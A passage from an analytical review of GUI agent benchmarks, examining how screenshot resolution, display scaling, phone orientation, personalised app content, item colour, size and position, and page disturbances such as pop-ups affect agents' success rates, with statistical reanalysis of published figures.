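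Some of these differences could also be due to chance. If each score comes from a single run and varies as much as the coding agents' scores did in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, adjusted for the smaller number of tasks, one agent's score could differ by about 5 points between two runs on the same desktop. The average for three agents could differ by about 3. The effects of the stars, the subtitle and the network error on UI-TARS are all within the margin for one agent. The gap between resolution change and pop-ups is also too small to rank one above the other.

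The pop-up ranks high partly because of how the program makes it. The message measures 960×540 pixels, a quarter of the screenshot, and can cover the buttons that the task requires. It exists only in the screenshot, so an agent that clicks "OK" to dismiss it clicks whatever lies underneath on the real desktop. A real pop-up would close, so the test may overstate the harm that ordinary pop-ups do.

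The stars also alter only the screenshot and can cover parts of the interface, but they don't change its size or coordinates. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored less than 1 point lower with them, so clutter on the image is evidently not enough to cause a collapse like the one with half-size screenshots.

### Why large screens are hard

OSWorld and AgentHijack shrank screenshots of an ordinary full-HD desktop. People who edit video or design machine parts often work on much larger screens, with dense rows of small controls. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) built a grounding test from such screens. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of the software recorded the screens, during their normal work where possible, and marked the correct targets.

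The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot, whose screenshots are cropped. Multiplying that share by the number of patches gives a rough idea of what the model has to work with:

- With a limit of 1,280 patches, the average ScreenSpot-Pro target fills 0.9 of a patch, while the average target in the original ScreenSpot fills about 26.
- With Claude's high-resolution limit of 4,784 patches, the ScreenSpot-Pro target fills up to 3.3.
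- With the 8,160 patches that GPT-6 Astra uses for a 3840×2160 screenshot, it fills 5.7.

A fixed size limit shrinks the largest screenshots the most. Screenshots in *ScreenSpot Pro Lite*, a subset of the benchmark, are up to about 6,020 pixels wide. Shrinking the widest to 1,456 pixels wide reduces a 24-pixel menu item to less than 6 pixels.

Li and colleagues found that four older models became less accurate on the easier ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark as targets got smaller. The small and large targets were different elements, so size may not be the only cause. Small elements are often icons without labels, and professional software has many icons that rarely appear on the web pages used for training. In the original ScreenSpot-Pro tests, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 28.1% of text targets but only 4.0% of icons.

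### Cropping, and the rise from 18.9% to 92.7%

Cropping provides better evidence about size because it keeps the target the same. OS-Atlas-7B scored 18.9% on full screenshots. Li and colleagues then had the model click once on the full screenshot, used a program to crop a square around that click, and had the model try again on the crop. With squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the score rose to 40.2% without additional training.

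The size of the square affected the score, which was only 25.1% at 512 by 512 pixels and 40.1% at 1,280 by 1,280. A small square removes context that helps identify the target, and a 512-pixel square leaves out the target itself if the first click was more than 256 pixels off horizontally or vertically. A large square brings back some of the original problem, since the model must process more of the screen at once.

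Their more elaborate method, ScreenSeekeR, reached 48.1%. GPT-4o suggests regions where the target is likely to be, such as the toolbar of an open window, and OS-Atlas-7B searches them in ever smaller crops. GPT-4o hit only 0.8% of targets when it had to give the coordinates itself, yet it was good at suggesting where to look. (The gain over 18.9% is about 155%, not the 254% that the paper gives.)

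Later work trained models to narrow the screen area themselves. The model in *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, focuses on successively smaller parts of the screen and scores 52.8%. The same method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 26.8% to 38.7%. As with the crops in *ScaleDiag*, these gains could come from larger targets or from less clutter.

The highest reported score now appears to be 92.7%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 for the model of the same name. The same comparison lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra's predecessor. GPT-6 Astra worked without tools, so its score can't be due to a separate program that crops or magnifies the screenshot.

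OpenAI doesn't explain the improvement. Accepting large screenshots without shrinking them probably helps, but better training may matter just as much. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the same screenshots at several sizes, with its click coordinates correctly scaled back to the original screen each time, could separate the two effects. A large drop in accuracy with smaller images would also give developers who shrink screenshots to save money a reason to reconsider.

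ScreenSpot-Pro shows each screen at only one resolution, so it can't show whether a model's accuracy stays the same when the resolution changes. A high score means that the model can find small targets. Coordinate conversion is less of a concern than in AgentHijack because the models don't control a mouse, but evaluators still have to convert each model's answer into a position on the original screenshot. Li and colleagues adapted their scoring to the models' different answer formats.

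### Display scaling is still untested in these experiments

Li and colleagues turned off monitor scaling when they recorded the screens for ScreenSpot-Pro. Many people with 3840×2160 monitors turn scaling up to make text readable, so targets on their screens are larger than in these screenshots. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't include a version of each screen with scaling turned on, and the resolution tests in OSWorld and AgentHijack don't change the setting.

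Three desktops with the same tasks would isolate its effect:

| Desktop | Room for content | Height of the menu item in the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 at 100% | Ordinary | 24 pixels |
| 3840×2160 at 200% | Ordinary | 48 pixels |
| 3840×2160 at 100% | Four times as much | 24 pixels |

The two 3840×2160 desktops differ only in display scaling. If an agent does worse at 100% than at 200%, the cause could be smaller targets or the additional content in view, as with browser zoom. The 3840×2160 desktop at 200% has the same layout as the lower-resolution desktop but shows it in more detail. A drop in performance between those two would therefore point to screenshot resizing or coordinate conversion.

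## Icon placement, font size and orientation on phones

The desktop experiments did not vary display scaling, but *B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) had already varied it on Android phones, along with icon placement, wallpaper, theme and language. GPT-4o completed 56% of the tasks on a standard phone and 43% on a heavily altered one. More recent mobile tests have used a tablet in landscape, smaller text and apps filled with different people's records. The tablet caused the clearest drop, with nine agents together completing 35 of 180 tasks on a phone and 20 on the tablet.

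### How a phone's layout changes

An app on a phone normally fills the whole screen, so the agent has no window to move or enlarge. This avoids the problem that made GPT-4V fail in OSWorld's window tests. Display scaling and rotation can still change how much room an app has.

Android measures layouts in units whose size in pixels depends on the dots-per-inch (DPI) setting. A screen's width in these units is its width in pixels × 160 ÷ DPI, so a screen 1,080 pixels wide is 411 units wide at 420 DPI and 320 units wide at 540 DPI. At the higher setting, everything is 29% larger, and fewer icons and rows fit. A separate font setting changes only the text, but in nearly every app, whereas browser zoom affects only web pages.

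Rotating a phone swaps the screen's width and height. On a 1080×2400 screen, a list with rows 200 pixels high has room for 12 rows in portrait and 5 in landscape, ignoring toolbars. In landscape, the agent therefore has to scroll before it can tap the seventh row. The rows keep their height in pixels, and the screenshot has the same number of pixels in either orientation, so the usual resizing rules shrink both screenshots by the same factor. Unlike browser zoom, rotation can therefore rearrange a screen without changing the size of the targets.

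### Randomised phones in 2024

Lee and colleagues prepared 45 device configurations, 35 for training agents and 10 for testing them. All the training devices were Pixel 3 phones. The test devices also included three other Pixel models and a tablet, and had three language and region settings that the training devices lacked. The 131 tasks were everyday ones, such as setting an alarm or opening an app.

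Most of the agents worked from Android's description of the screen rather than from screenshots. A program turned this description into a numbered list of elements, and a language model chose which element to tap. The main test ran three such agents on all the tasks, three times on each of three test phones.

| Phone | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with every needed app on the home screen | 55.7% | 39.7% | 36.9% |
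| Icons rearranged and resized | 48.9% | 31.3% | 19.3% |
| Icons rearranged and resized, new wallpaper, Korean | 42.7% | 25.4% | 16.8% |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the causes of the drops are more useful. Remembered positions can't explain the drops because, as in OSWorld's window tests, the agents only chose elements by number. The wallpaper can't have mattered either, because the agents never saw it.

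The agents did worse because some apps were no longer on the home screen. When GPT-4o couldn't find Wikipedia there, it sometimes tapped the Walmart icon instead of looking elsewhere. The step limits were tight, with only four steps allowed for opening an app, so a wrong guess left few steps to recover.

Lee and colleagues also changed one setting at a time for GPT-4o. Moving the icons hurt performance the most. GPT-4o did worse with a larger display setting than with a smaller one, and switching the phone to French made little difference. Display scaling can also change the controls. For example, the picker for setting an alarm is a round clock face on one phone and a rectangular one on another. When larger elements hurt a text-only agent's performance, the cause must be such changes or having fewer elements on the screen. An agent that uses screenshots would face the same difficulties,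 though it might find the larger targets easier to hit.

Giving GPT-4o screenshots as well as the list lowered its average on six harder tasks from 49% to 39%. But the screenshots were only 256×512 pixels, less than a quarter of the width of a 1,080-pixel screen, so the result is weak evidence about agents that receive full-size screenshots.

One agent, a small network trained to imitate people, learned to act from images alone. It received the screen at 128×256 pixels and chose among 378 fixed places to tap. When the task was to open the "add a language" page, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on the training phones but less than 60% on the test devices. Training on 35 phones instead of 7 raised its test score on this task from 23% to 53%. However, the larger set also contained 210 demonstrations instead of 42, so the improvement may have come from the extra demonstrations rather than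 the variety of phones.

### A tablet in landscape

In *VenusBench-Mobile*, Gong and colleagues repeated 20 tasks with two appearance changes. The dark theme left the total number of successes unchanged. The other change replaced a 1080×2400 phone in portrait with a 2560×1600 tablet in landscape.

| Agent | Tasks completed on the phone, of 20 | On the tablet, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 8 | 4 |
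| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 7 | 6 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 5 | 3 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 3 | 1 |
| UI-Venus-7B | 3 | 1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 3 | 0 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **35** | **20** |

Seven agents did worse on the tablet and none did better, but no single agent's decline is convincing. Even if GPT-5.1 lost four tasks and gained none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

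The combined result is stronger. The scores don't show how many tasks were lost or gained on the tablet, but both numbers have an upper limit. In five cases an agent completed the same task in all of the benchmark's settings, so at least five successes occurred on both devices. There were therefore at most 30 losses and 15 gains, for which McNemar's formula gives (30 − 15 − 1)² ÷ 45 = 4.4, above the threshold of 3.84. The value would be higher if more successes occurred on both devices. However, the calculation treats the 180 pairs as independent, even though all nine agents had the same 20 tasks and three of them used the same model for clicking. The tablet probably made the tasks harder, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

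Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to a dependence on vertical phone layouts. That is plausible, but the tablet's screen also has 58% more pixels and room for different layouts. Testing a phone turned on its side would have isolated the effect of orientation better.

The agents together completed 35 tasks with the original instructions, 34 with instructions in Chinese and 36 with reworded English instructions. GPT-5.1 went from 8 completed tasks to 3 with the Chinese instructions, but gains by other agents offset most of that drop.

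A separate set of tasks includes interruptions, such as incoming calls and app crashes. These tasks have no version without interruptions, so there is no baseline for measuring a drop in performance. The agents averaged 32% on them, higher than in any other category, probably because the underlying tasks were adapted from AndroidWorld, an easier benchmark.

### Smaller text and a rotated phone

*RealGUINoise* (Wu et al.) includes two display changes on Android among its many disturbances. "Font Scale" shrinks text and other interface elements throughout an app, and "Orientation Flip" turns the app from portrait to landscape.

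The mobile part has 35 tasks, seven in each of five apps, and seven kinds of disturbance. That suggests one task per app for each disturbance, so smaller text and rotation would have five tasks each. With five tasks, the result of a single task changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues classify these two changes as visual disturbances, along with a dark overlay and a full-screen promotion. Under the four together, the agent AppAgent lost 62.5% of its successes, and Mobile-Agent-E lost 12.5%. Each agent had solved 14 of the 35 tasks on the clean apps by the Pass@3 measure, so the only whole numbers that fit these percentages are a fall from 8 tasks to 3 for AppAgent and from 8 to 7 for Mobile-Agent-E.

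Smaller text and rotation probably weren't serious obstacles for Mobile-Agent-E, although Pass@3 could hide a loss of reliability. AppAgent's five lost tasks could have come from any mixture of the four disturbances, and a full-screen promotion is at least as likely a cause as small text. Both agents used GPT-5.5, so the gap between them must come from chance or from how the agents are built. AppAgent lost tasks even though it had a structured list of the screen's elements to choose from.

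Many people with poor eyesight need larger text, but *RealGUINoise* only shrinks text and *VenusBench-Mobile* doesn't change its size. Neither shows how newer agents handle larger text, the setting that was harder for GPT-4o in 2024.

### The same app with another person's records

Two phones with identical settings still look different, because their apps show different messages, orders and songs. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, analysed recordings from 83 people's phones, divided into stretches of activity on a single screen. In 86% of these stretches, the screen contained text that appeared for only one user of the app. (Their count includes times and numbers.)

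The experiment used ten user profiles from PersonaLens, an existing benchmark for personalised assistants, and simulated versions of ten apps, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, on the existing MobileGym platform. Software selected posts, songs or places to match each user's interests and put them into the apps' lists, most of which held 20 items in shuffled order. The layout and controls stayed the same. The target was an item that every user had, such as a particular post, in half the tasks, and came from the user's own records in the rest. Each agent attempted 120 tasks for each user, or 1,200 in all.

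The six agents, all open models, completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks. When Park and colleagues counted only tasks that an agent completed for all ten users, the figures fell to between 16.7% and 25.8%. Agents often completed a task, such as opening a given post, for some users but not for others.

Average success across the six agents varied much less between users, from 43.8% to 53.1%. The range was 6.9 points with shared targets and 13.6 points with personal targets.

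Some of that spread would appear even if the records made no difference. Each user had 360 runs with each kind of target. If each run succeeded or failed independently at the average success rate, a user's score would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the best and worst of ten users would typically be about 8 points apart. This comparison is rough because tasks differ in difficulty and the agents saw the same screens, but the 6.9-point range is no evidence that some users' records make shared targets harder to find. The range for personal targets is larger than 8 points, but those targets differ from user to user.

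So the records mostly changed *which* tasks failed for each user, much as restyling did in *GUI-Perturbed*. Separating the effect of the records' content from the effect of their order would require a second shuffle of the same person's records.

Park and colleagues also split the tasks into steps. Agents' completion rate was 12 percentage points lower for steps on screens with personal content than for steps on screens that were the same for everyone. However, the two sets of steps also required different actions. Opening a "Me" tab is easier than finding one post in a feed, whether or not the feed is personalized, so the 12-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of personal content.

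Only part of this experiment concerns appearance. With a shared target, the request, the app's functions and the correct outcome are the same for every user, while the target's position and neighbours change. But the content of those neighbours can also mislead an agent. In one failure, an agent opened a Reddit post with a title similar to that of the correct post, which had not yet scrolled into view. Another user's feed might not contain a similar title, and changing the font or theme never adds one. With a personal target, the request and the correct answer also change, which makes it a different task.

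The study also gives better evidence than Lee and colleagues did that varied training helps. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on demonstrations raised its success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Park and colleagues then had the model practise the same task with two users' records and rewarded the attempts that did better on personal screens. Overall success rose to 64.5%, and the share completed for all ten users rose to 27.5%. Practising with eight users was about 9 points better than practising with one, for the same number of practice runs. The test users' records were new to the model but the kinds of task were not, so the gain may be smaller in unfamiliar apps.

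## Position, size and colour of items on a page: the visual-attribute tests

Park and colleagues' agents had to find one particular item, so any other choice was an error. People also give agents requests with several acceptable answers, such as finding a good hotel in San Francisco, and the look of the page could affect which one the agent picks. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) restyled one item on a page in 48 ways without changing its text and counted how often agents clicked it. Coloured backgrounds raised the item's click rate by about 12 percentage points on average. Moving it into a sidebar lowered the rate at which one agent clicked it from 36% to 6%.

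### One item in 48 versions

Yu and colleagues call their method VAF, for "visual attribute factors". They saved listing pages from five websites: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels in San Francisco on Booking, hotels near Yellowstone on Expedia and news stories on NPR. The target was always the first item on the page. Each version of a page changed one thing about the target's card, the box that holds its picture and text: its background colour, text colour, typeface, font size, card size, sharpness, place in the list, or position on the page (banner, header or sidebar).

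The four agents were UI-TARS-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B and OpenAI's Computer Use Agent, all well behind today's strongest models. They saw 1280×1200 pixels of the page at a time and could scroll. Their prompt was to choose the best item, and they could click as soon as they found a good one. Each agent had 50 trials per version, with enough randomness in its output that its choices could vary.

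No choice in these tests was wrong, since an agent that passes over the Holiday Inn for another decent hotel has not failed. The results therefore measure how visual attributes influence decisions, and can't be added to the error rates from other experiments. The influence still matters because users presumably don't want an agent to choose a hotel for the colour of its box.

Yu and colleagues use two measures:

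- The target click rate is the share of trials in which the agent's click lands inside the target's bounding box.
- The target mention rate is the share of trials in which the agent's written reasoning names the target or clearly describes it, according to a language model that acts as judge.

### Colour, size and type

Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by a reported 11.7%, averaged over seven colours. This should mean percentage points, because Yu and colleagues define an effect as the click rate for the changed version minus the rate for the original. It also fits the separate scores for OpenAI's agent, which clicked the original in 36.4% of trials and the six most successful coloured versions in 47.0% to 49.6%, a gain of 11 to 13 points. The four agents averaged 30.5% on the original pages, so 11.7 points is a relative increase of about 38%.

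Changing the background colour did not always raise the click rate. Green raised GLM's rate from 28% to 77%, but one shade of purple lowered it to 6%. The same purple raised the rate for OpenAI's agent to 44.5%. This purple is not among the seven colours in the study's list of versions, so the average of 11.7 points probably excludes it.

For card size, the reported gains are 12% at a scale of 1.2 and 20% at 1.5, both measured against a card shrunk to 0.8 rather than the original. These are probably percentage points too, because Qwen3-VL's click rate rose from 10% at the smallest size to 68% at the largest. If all four agents count equally, that 58-point rise accounts for most of the 20-point average, and the other three gained an average of only about 7 points. UI-TARS clicked the shrunken card more often than the original, in 33% of trials compared with 26%.

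Some of the gain may come from badly aimed clicks rather than preference. A card at 1.5 times its normal width and height has 2.25 times the area, so such clicks are more likely to land on it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that font styling has only a minor influence. "Inconsistent" would describe the typefaces better. Arial doubled GLM's click rate, from 28% to 56%, and cut Qwen3-VL's from 32% to 10%. An average over agents hides such effects, much as a small net change can hide many flips. (The typeface Roboto, with which UI-TARS-1.5 did badly in one OpenApps test, *raised* UI-TARS's click rate here by 11 points.)

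Font size had a more consistent effect. At 24 pixels, the rate rose by 15 points for UI-TARS, 11 for Qwen3-VL and 27 for GLM, while at 14 pixels it fell by 8 points for UI-TARS and 23 for Qwen3-VL. Larger text seems to attract clicks, as larger cards do, though 24 pixels was smaller than NPR's original text, which measured 28.8 pixels.

Each average comes from 250 trials, so two versions that attract an agent equally could easily differ by up to 8 points by chance. The published scores for each agent are also the ten highest and ten lowest of 48, and chance tends to exaggerate extremes. The effects of green on GLM and of card size on Qwen3-VL are far too large to be explained by chance, but a gain of 10 points for a single typeface is weak evidence of a real effect.

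### Why early items get more clicks

Moving the target from first to last place in the list lowered its click rate for every agent, to 11% for UI-TARS, 12% for Qwen3-VL, 3% for GLM and under 1% for OpenAI's agent. Shuffling elements did little net harm in *GUI-Perturbed*, where the instruction specified what to click, so order evidently matters much more when the agent has to choose.

OpenAI's agent mentioned the target item in 65% of trials when it came first on the page and in 15% when it came last. An agent that stops scrolling early never sees the last item, and the prompt's instruction to decide when they found a good option encouraged agents to stop early.

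Stopping early can't be the only reason, because order also matters when every item is in view. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's appeal, U. In their model, the chance that an agent picks product j is

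exp(Uⱼ) ÷ (sum of exp(U) over all eight products)

If the products were identical and position had no effect, each would get 12.5% of the choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated share is 4.5% in the bottom right corner and about 27% in the second position of the top row. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Gemini preferred the two columns on the right.

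Allouah and colleagues then replaced the page with a plain text list of the same product data. Strong position effects remained, and telling the models to ignore position did not remove them. So a preference for early items doesn't depend on seeing a page, and some of the order effect that VAF measures as visual may come from how language models process lists.

### Noticing and choosing in the sidebar

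When the target moved to the sidebar, clicks fell for all four agents, but mentions did not fall in step.

| Agent | Click rate, original | Click rate, sidebar | Mention rate, original | Mention rate, sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent | 0.364 | 0.055 | 0.648 | 0.450 |
| UI-TARS | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.556 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.550 | 0.253 |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.280 | 0.130 | 0.414 | 0.420 |

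OpenAI's agent made 56 clicks on the original for every 100 mentions. At that ratio, a mention rate of 0.450 would give a click rate of 0.253, but the actual rate was 0.055. Fewer mentions therefore account for about 11 of the 31 percentage points lost, and the other 20 were lost even though the agent had named the item. UI-TARS made 46 clicks per 100 mentions, which would give a click rate of 0.071 in the sidebar. The actual rate was 0.060, so nearly all of its loss is associated with fewer mentions.

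This suggests that UI-TARS mostly overlooked the item in the sidebar, while OpenAI's agent often saw it but chose something else. GLM resembles OpenAI's agent, since it mentioned the item as often as before but clicked it half as often.

But mentioning an item is a poor measure of noticing it. The prompt required agents to begin their reasoning by describing every visible item, so an agent could name the target without considering it. Agents that followed this instruction should have named the first item on the original page almost every time, yet the mention rates for that item range from 41% to 65%. GLM clicked the green version in 77% of trials and mentioned it in 40%, so in at least 37% of trials it clicked an item that the judge did not find in its reasoning.

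The click rate is also ambiguous, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that aimed at the target and missed from one that picked another item. When the target was in the page header, GLM mentioned it in 92% of trials but clicked it in 14%. GLM may have rejected the item, or tried to click it and missed. The prompt repeatedly warns agents not to reuse their scrolling coordinates for clicks, which suggests that this kind of error was already known. A map of the clicks that missed the target would show whether they landed on other items or on empty space.

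An item moved to the sidebar also loses first place in the list. This loss may explain the whole effect for GLM, whose click and mention rates were almost the same with the target in the middle of the list (0.110 and 0.410) as in the sidebar. UI-TARS clicked the target in 19% of trials when it was in the middle, three times as often as in the sidebar. For OpenAI's agent, the middle position is not among the ten worst versions, so its click rate there was at least about 25%. The sidebar itself must have made these two agents less likely to choose the item, or kept them from seeing it.

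The sidebar averages may cover fewer sites than the originals, because Yu and colleagues mark some versions as not applicable to some pages. A rate of 0.055 matches 11 clicks in 200 trials, which would be four sites, but no whole number of clicks in the 250 trials for all five. Even if OpenAI's agent had clicked the item every time in the original version of the omitted site, its original average on the other four would have been 0.205, so the sidebar would still have cut clicks by nearly three quarters. The drop is too large to be luck on these pages, but it could well be smaller on others.

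### Is a sidebar item an advertisement?

Websites often put advertisements in sidebars and banners, so an agent looking for the best hotel might reasonably trust a listing there less. In that case, moving a listing to the sidebar changes the evidence about the hotel as well as the listing's appearance. On this view, OpenAI's agent showed good judgement when it named the sidebar item but clicked another.

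The mock-shop results suggest that distrust of advertising is too weak to explain so large a drop. When Allouah and colleagues added a "Sponsored" label to a product without moving it, the label cut a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. That is a relative loss of 11% to 21%, compared with 54% to 85% for VAF's sidebar. The comparison is rough because the models and pages differ, but an explicit label should be a stronger sign of advertising than a position.

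Tests with real advertising formats are harder to interpret. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) asked agents to subscribe to a copy of an Austrian news site. No agent clicked the vertical banners at the sides. OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, used the "Subscribe" link at the top in all 30 of its recorded runs. These results may not show that agents avoid advertisements, because the banners were images without buttons. When the researchers laid a button over each banner, agents that read the page's code clicked the left one. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025), an earlier travel-booking experiment, found that agents neither ignored advertisements nor systematically avoided them.

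The defence is weaker for UI-TARS. It rarely mentioned the sidebar hotel, so it probably didn't consider the hotel's merits and reject it. Skipping a sidebar unread can be a sensible habit, but here it led the agent to miss a hotel it had often picked from the main list at the same price and rating.

Two more versions of the page would help to show whether agents are responding to the target's position or to signs of advertising. One would keep the target in first place but label it "Sponsored", and the other would put it in the sidebar under a heading such as "More results". If agents avoid only the "Sponsored" target, they are responding to advertising, and if they avoid only the sidebar target, the position itself is the cause.

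Colour can also carry meaning. Sites usually colour a single card to promote it, so agents may take the colour as a recommendation. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" label raised the chance of selection to between 20% and 43% for an item that would otherwise have had a 10% chance. Discount banners also steer agents strongly and reduce how much they explore, according to *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026). Unlike a green background, though, a discount gives the agent new information about the price.

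### The comparison with people

Yu and colleagues compare their results with published research on human browsing. People also notice strong colours and large elements first, and give most of their attention to the top of a page. In *Banner Blindness*, Nielsen (2007) reported eye-tracking evidence that people rarely look at display advertisements. Yu and colleagues infer from such parallels that agents and people have internalised similar expectations about layout.

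The parallels support only the conclusion that the effects on agents and people run in the same direction. No people chose from the VAF pages, so the agents' click rates can't be compared with human ones, and a sidebar position might reduce people's interest in a hotel more or less than it did for OpenAI's agent. Similar behaviour can also have different causes. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents' choices in shopping experiments were strongly biased, even though agents lack the mental limits that shape human biases. In the mock shop, the top-row preference persisted when the items were shown as a text list, where the way eyes move over a page can't be the reason.

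Owens, Chaparro and Palmer (2011), in *Text Advertising Blindness*, found that people miss information in text advertisements more often at the right of a page than at the top. UI-TARS and GLM followed the same pattern, with mention rates of 0.155 and 0.420 in the sidebar against 0.400 and 0.920 in the header. OpenAI's agent mentioned the item slightly more often in the sidebar than in the header (0.450 against 0.400), but clicked it less than a third as often in the sidebar.

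## Appearance changes compared with other disturbances: the RealGUINoise tests

The shopping and hotel pages that Yu and colleagues restyled had no interruptions, but ordinary websites show cookie banners, load slowly and ask visitors to prove that they are human. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu and colleagues compared visual disturbances with other everyday problems of this kind. Visual disturbances lowered agents' success rate by 16.0% in relative terms, the smallest drop among four categories. However, this category includes banners and pop-ups, and there are no separate success rates for changes to fonts or spacing.

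### Clean and disturbed versions of 207 tasks

Wu and colleagues saved pages from sites such as Google, Wikipedia, Amazon and the BBC, then edited the code to make disturbed versions. The 172 web tasks and the 35 phone tasks cover 42 kinds of disturbance. (The separate counts, 39 for the web and 7 for phones, add up to 46.)

Seven existing agent programs attempted the tasks, five on the web and two on phones. Six ran on GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at each version of a task, with at most ten steps per attempt. The results are Pass@3 scores, which count a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, so they can hide a loss of reliability.

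GPT-5.5 also judged the runs, most of which came from agents built on GPT-5.5 itself. It was given a description of the disturbance, so the judging was not blind. In a pilot study, it agreed with people 94.4% of the time on task completion and 97.2% on safety. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for task completion and 0.84 for safety. All these figures fit a sample of 36 runs in which the judge and the annotators each labelled only three or four unsafe, which is very few for measuring agreement on safety.

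### Losses in the four categories

| Category | What the disturbance affects | Examples | Relative fall in Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | What the agent sees | Smaller text, a cookie banner | 16.0% |
| Behavioural | How the interface responds to actions | A menu that opens only when the pointer hovers over it, a verification prompt | 23.1% |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean | Misleading labels, text in a regional dialect | 26.7% |
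| Temporal | When content becomes available | Very slow loading, an incoming phone call | 35.3% |

An agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks on clean pages would solve 42 after a 16.0% fall and about 32 after a 35.3% fall.

The ranking depends partly on how severe each disturbance was, and there is no common scale for comparing, for example, smaller text with a ten-second delay. Some of the temporal disturbances are clearly severe. One replaces the requested page with an error message, and another shows a "retry" button that always leads back to the same error. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps, so the tasks were possible, but an agent that takes a detour can easily run out of steps. In one published example, an agent that had to find a white dress in a shop clicked a deceptive banner, searched the page's source code, returned to the shop's search box and reached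 the step limit before it could answer.

The phone results show the same order. The two phone agents' combined total fell from 16 tasks to 10 under visual disturbances, and from 12 to 2 with calls, notifications and an intrusive keyboard.

### What counts as visual

The web disturbances that Wu and colleagues class as visual include at least 16 types:

- **Text styling:** a different typeface, smaller text, low-contrast text, tighter line spacing, tighter letter spacing and a heavy text shadow.
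- **Colour or sharpness of the whole page:** inverted brightness, washed-out colours, and blur combined with grey.
- **Added content:** a cookie banner, an autoplaying video, a second web page embedded in a window, a transparent embedded page that intercepts clicks, and a pop-up with a tiny close button.
- **Other changes:** a flashing element and automatic translation into another language.

Text styling and page-wide colour changes count as appearance changes here. Cookie banners do not, because they add a step to the task. Nor do transparent pages, which change what a click does, or translation, which changes the words.

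Wu and colleagues report success results for only a few individual disturbances. The loss in success was near zero for blurred and washed-out pages and as high as 100% for embedded pages. They give no figure for any of the six kinds of text styling. Any such figure would be imprecise, because 172 web tasks spread over 39 disturbances leave only four or five tasks for each.

The results for each agent are a better clue. They also show how the agents find things on the screen, which matters for a later comparison.

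| Agent | What it receives | How it picks a target | Fall under visual disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Tool output, no screenshots | Tool calls | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshots | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshots | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshots, plus recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshots and element text | Elements | 20.0% |
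| Browser-Use | Screenshots and the page's element structure | Elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshots and an element list | Elements | 62.5% |

Losses vary more between agents than between categories. The unweighted average of the seven losses is 22.8%, so the published 16.0% must give more weight to agents with small losses, perhaps because they had more tasks or more successes to begin with.

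OpenManus gets no picture of the page, so a new typeface can't have caused its 6.2% loss, which must come from added content, translation or chance. Claude Computer Use and Self-Operating Computer are the web agents most vulnerable to altered text because they receive only screenshots, yet they lost only 6.6% and 10.1%.

Embedded pages alone could account for most of that. If the 16 types of disturbance count equally and every agent failed whenever a page was embedded, each web agent would lose about 6% of its successes. That is nearly the whole loss for OpenManus and Claude Computer Use, which would leave little to attribute to text styling. The equal weights are a guess, and a moderate loss may not show up in Pass@3. Still, 16.0% is probably too high an estimate of the loss from text styling for an agent that works from screenshots. A small loss would also be consistent with the earlier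 tests of smaller text and a script font, which found no clear harm.

### Coordinates or page elements

All three agents that choose coordinates lost less performance under visual disturbances than any of the three that choose elements, even though an element keeps its identity in the page's code whatever it looks like. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code can fail to match what is on the screen. For example, an agent might select a link from its list of elements while a banner covers that link, so the click hits the banner. An agent working from a screenshot is more likely to deal with the banner first.

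RealGUINoise calls the comparison exploratory and warns against reading it as cause and effect, because the agents also differ in platform, inputs and control loop. Even if the way of choosing targets made no difference, the three coordinate agents would have the three smallest losses of the six one time in 20. The results in the phone comparison differ by four tasks, and Claude Computer Use runs on a different model from the rest. OpenManus, which had the smallest loss of all, also fits the theory poorly because it operates pages through a structured browser tool, much as an element-choosing agent does.

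### The action difference rate

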